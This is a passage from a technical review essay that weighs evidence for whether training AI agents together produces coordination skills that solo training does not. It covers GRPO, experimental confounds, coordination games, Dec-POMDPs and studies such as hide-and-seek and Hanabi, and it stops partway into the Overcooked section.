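# Does training AI agents together produce abilities that training them alone does not?

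## What the claim says and what would test it

In multi-agent training, an AI model acts with other agents and earns its reward for the outcome of their interaction. In single-agent training, which is more common, a model acts alone and earns its reward for its own result. The difference matters because developers now often run language models in groups. For example, one model plans a piece of software, several write parts of it, and another checks the parts before they are added. Engineers call a fixed arrangement of model calls with assigned roles a workflow. The models in those roles have usually been trained to answer questions on their own, and only a written instruction, such as "you are the reviewer", prepares them for the job.

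Some researchers hold that agents learn to agree on who does what, keep track of a shared situation and adjust to partners by interacting with one another during training. They argue that training agents one at a time does not produce these skills, however capable each agent becomes. Testing this view takes care, because a team can outperform a single model for reasons unrelated to any skill at working together.

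### Who makes the claim

Park, Han and colleagues (2025) claim that training individual models alone is insufficient for collaboration. They introduced MAPoRL, a method in which several language models answer a question separately, discuss one another's answers and learn from how the exchange turns out. They observed that most earlier work had prompted off-the-shelf models and relied on their "innate capability for collaboration". In *Large Language Models over Networks*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) made the stronger claim that genuine cooperation emerges "only when all participating agents are cotrained simultaneously". They cite Park and colleagues for this and add no new evidence.

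Others would start earlier in a model's development. A language model first learns to predict text, in pre-training, and then learns to be useful, in fine-tuning. In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) object that developers train models in isolation to respond to users. They want pre-training to include cooperation and competition, an approach their slides call "Social Pre-Training". They consider fine-tuning insufficient by itself, which puts them at odds with Park and colleagues, whose method is a form of fine-tuning.

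The rival view is that larger models trained on more data will get better at collaboration, as they do at most things. *Single-Agent Scaling Fails Multi-Agent Intelligence* (Hu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) rejects this view and suggests training populations of models that differ in ability and aims. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, published in August 2026 by Anthropic, a leading developer, also concludes that coordination "doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence nor alignment at the individual level", although newer models did better in several of the company's own experiments. Anthropic called for environments that put social pressure on agents and for redesigning the systems in which agents would work. The redesign would require no training, so Anthropic's conclusion supports the first part of the claim, that individual strength is not enough, more than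 the second, that joint training supplies what is missing.

### Training one model, and training several

A policy is a trained model viewed as a rule that turns what an agent has observed into its next action or message. In reinforcement learning, the model acts, the outcome receives a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. When answers are checkable, a simple program can compute the reward. For example, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) compared final answers with known solutions in mathematics and ran code against test cases.

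DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scores each attempt at a question against other attempts at the same question. The model writes 16 of them. The advantage of an attempt is its reward, less the group's average, divided by the group's spread:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and get a reward of 1, while the other 12 get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The procedure then makes the text of the right attempts more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable, with limits on how much a single update can change the model. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

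Training a single agent already yields some of what people hope to get from teams. During training, the score of DeepSeek's model on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model was rewarded only for the correctness and format of its answers, but it also began to try alternative approaches and to check its own steps, which a separate reviewer does in a workflow.

The simplest way to extend GRPO to several agents is to compare joint attempts. *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes a task in which two models summarise the same post, one briefly and one at length, and the pair earns a single score. The advantage of a joint attempt is its score minus the group mean, and both models are updated with that number. If the short summary was excellent and the long one poor, both models still get the same signal. Working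 out which agent or message should be rewarded for a joint result is called credit assignment. In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave every role in a workflow the reward for the final answer, and found that wrong and unfinished outputs were rewarded whenever the team's answer was right.

Conversations over several turns also make GRPO harder to use, because its comparison is fair only when every attempt in a group answers the same prompt. *Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which one model writes code and another writes tests for it. By the second turn, the prompt contains the code and tests from the first, which differ between attempts, so the attempts are no longer comparable. The paper's method samples four candidate messages from one agent at the same point in the exchange, compares them, continues from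 the best and then does the same for the next agent. It also adds a local reward to the team's reward. The coder is rewarded for its own code's pass rate, and the tester for writing tests that a known-good program passes.

In co-training, two or more of the agents learn at the same time, so behaviour that suited a partner early in training may not suit it later. A frozen partner takes part in training without learning, which avoids this problem but lets the learner fit itself to one partner's quirks. *Multi-Agent Deep Research* (2025) compares the two approaches in a team with a main agent and sub-agents, and reports that co-training beat training only the main agent, which beat a single agent. Self-play uses copies of one model in every role. In *One Model, All Roles* (2026), for example, a single model speaks every part in a conversation. Developers must also choose between a shared policy,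 with one set of weights for all roles, and separate policies, with a different set for each role.

### Three skills, defined by what one could measure

Hu and colleagues divide multi-agent ability into understanding, planning, communication and adaptation. These categories are useful but too broad to test directly. Three narrower skills come up throughout the debate, and each has a behavioural measure.

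Role negotiation is the ability of agents with no settled roles, or with competing claims, to reach a division of work that they all follow. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026) measures a simplified form of it. Simulated robots on a grid each choose a goal, and when two or more choose the same one, each separately names the robot that should have it. The paper measures how often they name the same robot on the first try. Five of the seven off-the-shelf models agreed in more than 90% of conflicts, with the best agreeing in 99.0% and the weakest in 60.6%. Because agents can agree on a bad division, the paper scores the quality of each outcome separately.

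These figures may not reflect skill at dealing with others, because all the robots in a trial ran copies of one model, received almost the same prompt and knew that the others were identical. Such copies will tend to give the same answer with or without that skill. Negotiation in the everyday sense, with offers and concessions, requires agents that might disagree.

Evidence that agents divide their work does not show that the division helps. *Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of a planner, an executor and a reviewer, and recorded "functional collapse" whenever all three gave their own final answer in the first pass. Deleting the role instructions largely ended the specialisation but did not lower the accuracy of the first submitted answer.

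Shared state tracking means acting consistently with what has happened so far and what each of the others knows. A standard measure is the hidden-profile task, a group decision in which the facts everyone holds favour a wrong option, while facts known only to individual members reveal the right one. Anthropic gave such tasks to groups of four agents and compared the group's vote with a solo ceiling, the score of one agent holding all the facts. The gap is what the group lost in pooling its information. A careful test also logs the messages, because a member may have kept a decisive fact to itself or stated it without persuading the others, and the gap doesn't show which happened.

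Adjusting to peers means changing one's behaviour when a partner's behaviour changes, in a way that improves the result. The natural way to measure this is to keep the task fixed and swap the partner. Anthropic built one version in which four scripted scouts report on a situation the listening agent cannot see, and one scout lies at a set rate. The listener's decisions fall somewhere between those of a policy that trusts every report and one that works out who lies. Hu and colleagues see a reason to doubt ordinary training methods, which assume a single correct answer or preferred course of action, because behaviour that works with one partner may fail with another.

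### Three versions of the claim

The necessity version of the claim is that a skill cannot arise without multi-agent training. Yuan and colleagues assert an especially strict form of it, in which every agent must be learning at once. A single model that was trained alone and clearly shows the skill would disprove the claim. The robots of Sinishaw and colleagues come close to being such a counterexample for the bare ability to settle a contested goal, but they are not one for bargaining between agents with different information or interests.

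The advantage version of the claim is that joint training produces more of the skill than a comparable amount of single-agent training. This is a matter of degree, and it may hold for hidden-profile tasks but not for writing code. It matters most to developers deciding how to spend a fixed budget, who have little use for knowing what is possible in principle.

Spillover is the further idea that joint training improves how well a model later works alone. A model trained to answer critics might become better at criticising its own drafts. It might equally come to depend on the critic and do worse without one. Neither of the other two versions of the claim implies spillover, and testing for it requires running the model without a partner.

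Many published results support only the claim that interaction can produce an ability, though they sound like evidence that interaction is necessary for it. *One Model, All Roles* reports that a model became much more inclined to seek compromise during self-play, although no reward measured compromise. This is good evidence that interaction can produce the behaviour. To show that interaction is necessary, a study would also have to find that matched training without it fails to produce the behaviour.

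### The basic test

How a model learned is a separate question from how the researcher then tests it. Combining the two gives four cases. The numbers below are invented percentages of problems solved.

| | Tested alone | Tested together |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained alone** | 60 | 66 |
| **Trained together** | 61 | 71 |

The top right cell is the easiest to leave out of a study. To fill it, the researcher places the model trained alone in every role of the workflow, so that only the training differs between the two rows. In the invented case, this same-structure comparison gives joint training an advantage of 5 points (71 against 66). Spillover, the difference within the left column, is 1 point, which would be noise in most experiments. A researcher who skipped the top right cell would compare the jointly trained team with the lone model and report a gain of 11 points, more than half of which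 comes from the workflow.

Using an untrained model as the baseline makes joint training look even better. Suppose the untrained model solves 44% of the problems in the same workflow. Joint training then appears to add 27 points, but single-agent training would have added 22 of them.

Zeng and colleagues ran a design close to this one. They tested the base model alone and in the workflow, and they tested a model trained alone, both by itself and in every role. They also graded each role's answers inside the jointly trained teams, which gives a rough estimate for the bottom left cell. In two of the three workflows they studied, the model trained alone matched or beat the jointly trained team when it filled every role.

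For the necessity version, the cells should hold a measure of the skill itself, such as the share of hidden-profile tasks a group gets right. The number of problems solved is not enough, because a team can solve more problems without collaborating any better. Testing Yuan and colleagues' strict form also requires a third row, for a model trained with frozen partners. The label "trained alone" needs checking, because an off-the-shelf model may have had some multi-agent training before its release. Zeng and colleagues note, for instance, that the makers of Kimi K2.5 trained its orchestrator, the agent that directs the others, alongside frozen sub-agents.

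### Other explanations for a gain

The most obvious alternative explanation is extra computation at test time. Three models that answer and a fourth that combines their answers use several times as much computation as a single response, and a lone model also tends to improve with more attempts or more room to think. A fair test therefore gives both sides the same number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) or the same number of model calls. This can change the result. In the one workflow where joint training clearly did better, Zeng and colleagues found that letting the model trained alone write a longer response closed most of the gap at the larger model sizes.

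Teams that make the same number of calls can still receive different amounts of information. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, each time a team submitted an answer, an evaluator with access to the right answer returned a verdict, plus a hint if the team had failed. Reviewers with role instructions often withheld approval, so their teams submitted less often and received less feedback. When the researchers forced one such team to submit in every cycle, it recovered from 61.3% of its failed first answers, up from 19.8%, without retraining or changes to the role instructions. Someone who saw only the final scores might have attributed the improvement to better teamwork.

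A team of agents may get more training than a single agent. On the same set of problems, a team generates more text to learn from. When several workers share one set of weights, those weights can also receive several updates in the time a lone model receives one, as happened in some of Zeng and colleagues' runs. For a fair comparison, researchers have to state whether they matched the number of problems, tokens or updates, because matching one can leave the others unequal.

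When agents train together on mathematics problems, their team score may rise because they have become better at mathematics rather than at working together. Training the lone model on the same problems removes most of this uncertainty. Testing each agent alone before and after joint training helps resolve what remains. If solo accuracy has barely changed while team accuracy has risen, the gain comes from how the agents interact.

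A gain from joint training may still lie in a convention, a way of coordinating that works among agents trained together but that an outsider would not know. Zeng and colleagues describe a likely case, in which the workflow capped the length of each answer. The evaluator learned to send back answers that had hit the cap, and the generator learned to complete them on the next turn. Learning jointly produced a real gain, but it fits one cap and one partner and is hardly a general ability to take criticism. Pairing a trained agent with partners from outside its training run exposes such conventions. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, since co-training assumes a fixed team while agents on real networks belong to different owners. A related check is to change the task. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) trains models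 on several team games and tests them on games left out of training.

The hardest explanation to rule out is that the model already had the skill before it trained with other agents. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, much of it about people bargaining, delegating and misunderstanding one another. Anthropic concluded that its models understand in the abstract that sources have incentives and that consensus is not proof, and lack only the disposition to act on this without prompting. La Malfa and colleagues likewise point out that observers cannot easily distinguish newly emerged coordination from abilities a powerful general model already had. A fair test would therefore give the model trained alone good instructions, some worked examples and perhaps a little extra single-agent training before concluding that it lacks the skill. If the model then shows the skill,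 the necessity version is false for that skill. The advantage version could still be true, because a team that shares information unprompted is more useful than one that shares it only when asked.

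## Theoretical arguments for and against

Park and colleagues support their claim with a small mathematical game as well as experiments. Two agents work on a question for a set number of turns, and in every turn each agent either collaborates or acts independently. Each question has a collaboration threshold, C, which is the number of turns in which both agents must collaborate before each starts earning a synergy reward, R_syn, in every remaining turn. Until then, an agent earns R_col for a turn of collaborating and R_ind for a turn of acting independently. R_ind is larger than R_col, so an agent that collaborates gives up some reward at first and can recover it only if its partner collaborates too.

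### The two-turn game

Take the shortest version, with two turns and a threshold of one, and let R_ind = 0.5, R_col = 0.3 and R_syn = 1. If both agents collaborate in the first turn, each earns 0.3 and then 1. An agent that collaborates alone earns 0.3, and then does best to act independently for 0.5, because synergy can no longer pay. These are an agent's total earnings:

| | Partner collaborates in turn one | Partner acts independently |
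|---|---|---|
| **Agent collaborates in turn one** | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| **Agent acts independently** | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The first of two observations that Park and colleagues make concerns a fixed partner, which collaborates with some probability p and never learns. Collaborating pays when

p ≥ (R_ind − R_col) ÷ (R_syn − R_ind)

The threshold is the reward an agent gives up in the first turn by collaborating, divided by the reward synergy adds in the second. With these rewards it is 0.2 ÷ 0.5, so an agent should collaborate if its partner does so at least 40% of the time.

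Their second observation concerns two agents that both learn. Mutual collaboration is then an equilibrium, meaning that neither agent gains by changing its behaviour alone, provided that R_syn > 2R_ind − R_col. Here that is 1 > 0.7. But mutual independence is an equilibrium too, since an agent that collaborates alone drops from 1.0 to 0.8. To predict which of the two the learners will reach, Park and colleagues need a stricter condition:

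R_syn > 3R_ind − 2R_col

With the same rewards this is 1 > 0.9, so the prediction is that both agents collaborate. (The main text of the paper has two of the rewards swapped in one term of this condition. The version here is the one that the proof in its appendix establishes.)

The proof relies on a result about which of several equilibria players reach. Zhang (2012), in *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection*, studied players who begin by choosing at random and respond more and more sharply to differences in payoff. In a symmetric game with two actions, such players end up at the equilibrium whose action has the higher average payoff against a partner who chooses by coin flip. Against that partner, collaborating earns 1.05 on average and acting independently earns 1.0. The margin is small and the other equilibrium still exists, so agents that start out mostly independent could stay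 that way. Zhang and Hofbauer (2016), in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games*, showed that this prediction can fail when the two players' payoffs differ, as those of a planner and a reviewer might.

Park and colleagues present the game as a reason to train models together, but the two-turn version supports only the weaker claim that what an agent learns depends on how its partner behaves, whether or not the partner is learning. The condition for two learners to succeed is the same as the condition for one learner with a fixed partner when p is one half, so a partner that flipped a coin and learned nothing would be enough in exactly the same cases. Co-training can also do worse than training with a fixed partner. If R_ind rises to 0.6, two learners fail because 1 is less than 1.2, but a fixed partner that collaborates at least 75% of the time still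 makes collaborating worthwhile.

### Longer games

Park and colleagues also simulated games of 10 and 20 turns, where the threshold was about half the turns or more. Agents facing fixed partners, which collaborated with probability between 0.5 and 0.7, learned to avoid collaborating.

The reason is that an unreliable partner delays the reward. In a ten-turn game with the original payoffs and a threshold of five, an agent that always acts independently earns 5.0. An agent that keeps collaborating with a partner that does so 60% of the time needs about eight turns to reach the threshold, so it collects the higher reward for only about two turns and earns roughly 4.4 in total. With a partner that always collaborates, the same agent reaches the threshold in five turns and earns 6.5.

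So a reliable fixed partner would have sufficed here too. The partners in the simulations also ignored the history of the game, so an agent could not get them to collaborate by collaborating first. For the case where both agents learn, Park and colleagues computed an equilibrium without running any training, so the simulations do not show that two learners would reach it. They show that a partner acting at random can make collaboration unprofitable, but a frozen language model differs from such a partner because it reads and answers its partner's messages.

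### One policy for the whole team

One simple argument against the need for joint training is that if agents can pool everything they know, a single policy can write every message the team would have exchanged. Amato (2024) notes in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that when communication is fast, free and perfect, a single-agent method can control a whole team by taking all the agents' observations as input and choosing all their actions. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) proves that free communication reduces the team's problem to a single-agent one.

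*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) applies this reasoning to language models. It considers a workflow in which every role uses the same model and differs only in its instructions and tools. At each step, the model receives one role's instructions and the transcript so far, then writes the next message. A lone model given the same instructions and transcript has the same chance of writing any particular message. Since this holds at every step, the lone model and the workflow are equally likely to produce any complete transcript.

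The proof requires that the tools return the same result for the same input, that the choice of which agent acts next depend only on the visible transcript and the tool outputs, and that the team and the single agent both generate text by a deterministic rule or with shared random numbers. The practical version differs from the proof only in adding each role's instructions to the end of a running conversation instead of replacing the previous role's. On tests of coding, mathematics, question answering and travel planning, a single agent running on GPT-4o-mini still performed about as well as the team it imitated, at lower cost. A single running conversation also avoids the loss of information that can occur when one agent summarises its work for another.

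*End-to-End Optimization of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Search Systems* (2025) extends this equivalence from running models to training them. In its method, all roles share one policy, and each receives the final reward. Under these two conditions, every word the team generates contributes to the update as it would if one model had written the whole exchange as a single text, with the role instructions inserted at fixed points.

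Joint training cannot be necessary for an ability when the agents share weights, reward and information. In that case, a model that writes the whole exchange by itself and earns a reward for the outcome receives the same updates as the team, even though its training is single-agent. This argument does not show that every kind of single-agent training would produce the ability. A model trained only to answer questions has never practised reviewing answers, and its training may not find a policy that does both well, even though one exists.

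### What stops agents from pooling everything

Researchers describe teams that cannot share everything with a model called the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato defines it by the following parts:

- a set of agents, and a set of states that the world can be in;
- a set of actions for each agent;
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and everyone's actions;
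- one reward for the whole team, which depends on the state and everyone's actions;
- a set of observations for each agent, and the probability of receiving them;
- a number of steps, or a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

No agent sees the state directly. Each acts on its local history h, the record of its own observations and actions. For two agents, the chance of a pair of actions is therefore a product of two separate policies:

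π₁(a₁ | h₁) × π₂(a₂ | h₂)

A single controller that sees both agents' histories would use a policy π(a₁, a₂ | h₁, h₂), in which either action can depend on both histories. Suppose that each of two agents sees one coin, and the first must report whether the coins match. The controller is always right, but the first agent can do no better than guess unless the second sends it a message. One short message is enough, but the second agent has to know that the first needs the information. Hidden-profile tasks pose the same difficulty at a larger scale.

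*Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Liu and Amato, 2026) formalizes collaboration between language models in this form. An observation is a prompt, an action is a complete response, and a message to a partner is part of the action. Each agent keeps its own history, which has to fit in a limited context window.

Private information is the most obvious obstacle to a single policy. Agents that work for different companies may not be allowed to show each other their files, and each side may have reasons to withhold information. Where one developer owns every agent, the developer can often remove the obstacle by spending resources on communication. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) describes a variant of the Dec-POMDP in which agents incur a penalty for sending messages, and the designer can centralise the system at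 will by accepting that penalty. The one-policy argument is therefore strongest for small teams inside one company's software, the setting of many workflows that researchers study.

Even when no information is secret, a team of agents with separate contexts can be hard to replace with a single model. A hundred agents reading different documents may together take in more text than one model can hold, and Chen and colleagues point out that separate agents can also work in parallel. The equivalence proof also doesn't cover teams that mix different models, because one model does not write each message with the same probability as another. In a pilot test, the *Rethinking* paper found that a single model could match one automatically designed team made up of GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. This result covers only one mixed team, and the paper leaves open how much teams with better designs might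 gain from mixing models.

Unknown partners pose a harder problem. One policy can control every agent only if one developer controls them all, and an agent negotiating with another firm's agent controls only its own actions. Researchers call the problem of working with unfamiliar partners ad hoc teamwork. *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (2022) models it as a Dec-POMDP and generates a range of partner policies for an agent to train with.

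Separate information also makes a problem harder to solve. The time needed to find the best plan grows roughly exponentially with the size of the problem for one agent with a partial view, and roughly doubly exponentially for a team whose members each have their own partial view (a Dec-POMDP). *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) concludes from this that the team problem is not a single-agent problem "in disguise". These are worst-case results about finding the best possible plan, and they apply even to a planner given a full description of the task.

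The theoretical arguments for joint training do not establish that agents must acquire their skills by interacting. In principle, a planner with a full description of the task could compute a policy for each agent, and the agents would coordinate at their first meeting. Amato describes the most common approach in the field as a less extreme version of this, in which training uses information from all the agents and each agent then acts only on what it can see. Agents that have to act separately need compatible policies, and joint training is one way to produce them.

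### Frozen partners as part of the environment

When a partner's policy is fixed, a learner can treat the partner as one more feature of the world. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) gives the formal argument. The next state normally depends on the current state s, the learner's action a and the partner's action b. If the partner follows a known rule, one can average over what it might do:

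new transition probability = sum over b of (chance the partner plays b) × (chance of the next state given s, a and b)

The partner's policy becomes a hidden part of the state, so the learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem.

A whole team can learn in this way, one member at a time. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) solves team problems by fixing every policy but one, finding the best response to them, and moving on to the next agent. In the two-turn game, if the partner starts by collaborating half the time, the learner's best response is to collaborate. Once the learner is frozen, the partner's best response is to collaborate too, so they reach mutual collaboration without ever learning at the same time. If the partner instead starts at 30%, the learner chooses independence, the partner follows, and both are stuck at 1.0 when 1.3 is available.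 *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) likewise guarantees only a local optimum from this kind of procedure, a result that no agent can improve by changing alone.

Training with frozen partners can also teach an agent to adjust to its partner's behaviour. If half the partners in the ten-turn game always collaborate and half never do, an agent can collaborate once and continue only if its partner did too. It earns 6.5 with the first kind and 4.8 with the second, or 5.65 on average, compared with 5.0 if it never collaborates. This strategy requires the agent to respond to what its partner does, even though none of the partners is learning. An agent trained only with willing partners would have no reason to check, so it would keep collaborating with an unwilling one and earn 3.0. In this example, the variety of the partners matters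 more than whether they learn.

A frozen partner can still adapt during a game. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) allows the partner's policy to be any rule that maps its history to actions, even a learning algorithm that restarts in each game. A language model with frozen weights still counts as part of a stable environment, even though its behavior can change during a conversation. The partner can't be treated this way if it changes between training games and nothing in the learner's observations reveals the change.

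The claim about training together therefore combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that a model needs practice with partners that respond to what it does. The second, which Yuan and colleagues assert, is that those partners must be learning at the same time. The first is plausible wherever agents hold private information or meet strangers, because a fixed set of mathematics problems never responds to the model. The second has much weaker support in theory, since the two-turn game, one-at-a-time training and the mixed group of partners all produce collaboration without partners that learn at the same time.

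### Partners who are also learning

The best argument for training agents together is that it keeps giving them new problems. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a person alone at a 19 × 19 board, trying to surround as much territory as possible with black stones. Once the person learns the best solution, which is to place stones along the edge, there is nothing left to learn. With an opponent who is also improving, each good strategy one player finds gives the other a reason to find a reply, which the first player then has to deal with. The paper calls such a self-generated sequence of challenges an autocurriculum.

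They offer this as a hypothesis about what sometimes happens, and say that the challenges grow more complex only under certain conditions. Competition meets those conditions more readily than cooperation. In Park and colleagues' game, the curriculum ends as soon as both agents collaborate, because neither then has a reason to change. A developer could also build a curriculum from frozen partners by saving copies of a partner at different stages and presenting them in order of difficulty. It is less clear where those copies would come from if no agent had ever learned against a changing opponent. Simultaneous learning produces them without anyone having to know in advance what the next challenge should be.

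The same changes make learning less stable, which *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) calls the moving target problem. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that an agent's results can get worse even if it does nothing differently. In the two-turn game, an agent that always collaborates earns 1.3 while its partner does the same. If the partner's next update makes it collaborate only 30% of the time, the agent's average falls to 0.95, and what it has just learned is no longer correct.

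The mathematical guarantees behind single-agent methods assume an environment whose rules stay the same, which is not the case when other agents are also learning. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a survey of the theory, reports that agents that ignore this problem and learn independently may never converge, although they often perform acceptably in practice. This instability matters for the advantage version of the claim, because co-training may provide more useful experience and still do worse than the same amount of single-agent training if much of it goes to adapting to the other agents' changes.

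Some failures of joint training come from how rewards are compared, not from a moving target. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes work which found that GRPO is unstable when developers apply it unchanged to several language-model agents, because it compares every agent's rewards with a common average. If a coder's attempts usually score about 0.3 and a tester's about 0.8, the common average is 0.55. An unusually good attempt by the coder, scoring 0.4, still falls below that average, so the update makes it less likely. Comparing each agent's rewards only with that agent's other rewards restored stable training without freezing the partners.

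## Evidence from game-playing agents trained from scratch

Much of the early evidence for the claim comes from small neural networks that learned to play games. These networks started with random weights, so they had no information about the game, people or cooperation before training. Any skill they ended up with must therefore have come from training, whereas with language models the hardest explanation to rule out is that the skill was already there. The random start also makes it uncertain how far the results apply to language models, which are trained on a great deal of human conversation.

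### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known demonstration of an autocurriculum, the self-generated sequence of challenges that Leibo and colleagues describe. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place. The seekers cannot move for the first 40% of each game, which gives the hiders time to prepare. After that, each hider gains a point for every step in which all the hiders are out of the seekers' sight and loses a point otherwise. The seekers' rewards are the reverse. Agents get no direct reward for using the boxes or ramps.

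All the agents learned at the same time, with a shared policy, and six strategies appeared in order:

1. The seekers chased and the hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, the hiders built forts by pushing boxes together and locking them.
3. After another 75 million, the seekers used ramps to jump into the forts.
4. About 10 million games later, the hiders began moving the ramps to the edge of the area and locking them there.
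5. After 380 million games in all, the seekers climbed a locked ramp onto a box and rode the box to the fort, which a quirk of the simulation allowed.
6. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built.

Each new strategy counters the previous one, which is good evidence that interaction between learners can produce behaviour that nobody rewarded directly. Baker and colleagues did not test whether a stored series of frozen opponents would have had the same effect. The sequence also depended on variety in the starting layout as well as on the opponents, because fewer stages appeared when the researchers varied the layout less.

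The evidence about teamwork is weaker. Hiders often fetched separate boxes for the same fort, and teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, while teams of three locked 36% more. These figures compare team sizes, not training methods, so they cannot show that agents trained alone would have divided the work worse.

Baker and colleagues compared their agents with others trained on curiosity, a reward for reaching situations they had rarely seen. The curious agents moved boxes a great deal when the reward counted only the boxes' positions, but much less when it counted everything the agents could observe. Competition led agents to interact with the useful objects without anyone having to specify them in advance.

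The researchers then trained the agents further on each of five new tasks in the same world. Agents from hide-and-seek did slightly better than both curiosity-trained agents and fresh networks on three of them: returning to the starting point after locking a box, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the curiosity-trained agents at counting boxes that had moved out of sight. The last task was to build a shelter around a cylinder, which is close to what hiders had practised for hundreds of millions of games, but the hide-and-seek agents only matched the fresh networks and learned a little more slowly. These results are weak evidence of spillover at best. Baker and colleagues suspect that the networks stored their skills in a form that was hard to reuse.

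### How a convention forms

In hide-and-seek, an opponent soon exploits any weakness. Partners in a purely cooperative game have no such opponent, so they may settle on a convention that no one else understands.

Suppose a prize is behind either the left or the right door. A sender knows which, and can flash a red lamp or a blue one. A receiver sees only the lamp and opens a door, and both score a point if the prize is there. At first both act at random and succeed half the time. By chance, the sender flashes red slightly more often when the prize is on the left. The receiver now does a little better by opening the left door on red, so training strengthens that response. This makes red a better signal for left, so training also strengthens the sender's tendency to use it that way, and the pair soon succeeds every time.

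In a second training run, the first accident goes the other way and red comes to mean right. These are the scores over ten rounds when senders and receivers from the two runs play together:

| | Receiver from run 1 | Receiver from run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender from run 1** | 10 | 0 |
| **Sender from run 2** | 0 | 10 |

Each receiver scores 10 with its training partner. It averages 5, no better than guessing, when paired with senders from many separate runs, half using each convention.

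A receiver that starts with its training partner's convention but reverses it after a wrong door also scores 10 with that partner. With a stranger it averages 9.5, scoring 10 if they happen to share a convention and 9 if they don't. Only this receiver can adjust to its partner, yet it gets the same score in training as a receiver that follows one fixed rule. A score among training partners, however high, therefore cannot show that agents have a general skill of adjusting to peers.

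### Hanabi and Other-Play

The same thing happens in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. They build a stack in each colour, share a limited supply of hints about colours and numbers, and can score at most 25. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reported that agents from separate training runs scored only slightly above zero when they played together.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, showed that agents from separate training runs can interpret the same hint differently. They trained twelve agents with a leading self-play method, then paired each with the others, a test called cross-play. One agent used a hint about the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but an agent from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card.

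Their remedy, Other-Play, relies on the fact that the colours in Hanabi are interchangeable. Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of policies π₁ and π₂ with the highest joint score J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play looks for the highest average of

J(π₁, φ(π₂))

over every relabelling φ of the colours. In practice, each agent sees the colours under a different random relabelling in each training game, so a private code such as "red means discard" stops working. The researchers also tried an auxiliary task, in which agents learned to predict whether each of their cards was playable. These are the average scores:

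| Training method | With training partner | With agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores with training partners are almost the same in every row, while the scores with strangers range from 2.52 to 22.07.

Other-Play helps only when one of the game's options stands out. In a simpler game, two agents that have not trained together each pull one of ten levers and earn a reward if they choose the same one. Matching on any of nine levers earns 1, and matching on the tenth earns 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, so agents trained separately match about one time in nine. Agents trained with Other-Play all choose the tenth lever, so they match. Other-Play could not find a fixed rule that works for the two lamps, because nothing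 distinguishes red from blue. The receiver would have to learn its partner's convention during the game.

The researchers also recruited 20 people from a board game club, each of whom played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with an agent from earlier self-play work. They averaged 15.75 with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. That self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so a good score with similar agents did not predict a good score with people. Because Other-Play is also a form of multi-agent training, these experiments do not compare training together with training alone, but they do show that what agents learn together depends heavily on how the training is set up.

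### Cooking with people

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compared three ways of training agents to play a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. In the game, two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and carry it on a dish to the serving area, for a shared reward of 20. Some agents trained by self-play, some within a population of other agents, and some with a frozen model of a human player. This model was a network trained to imitate people in recorded games, with about 16 games for each of five kitchens.

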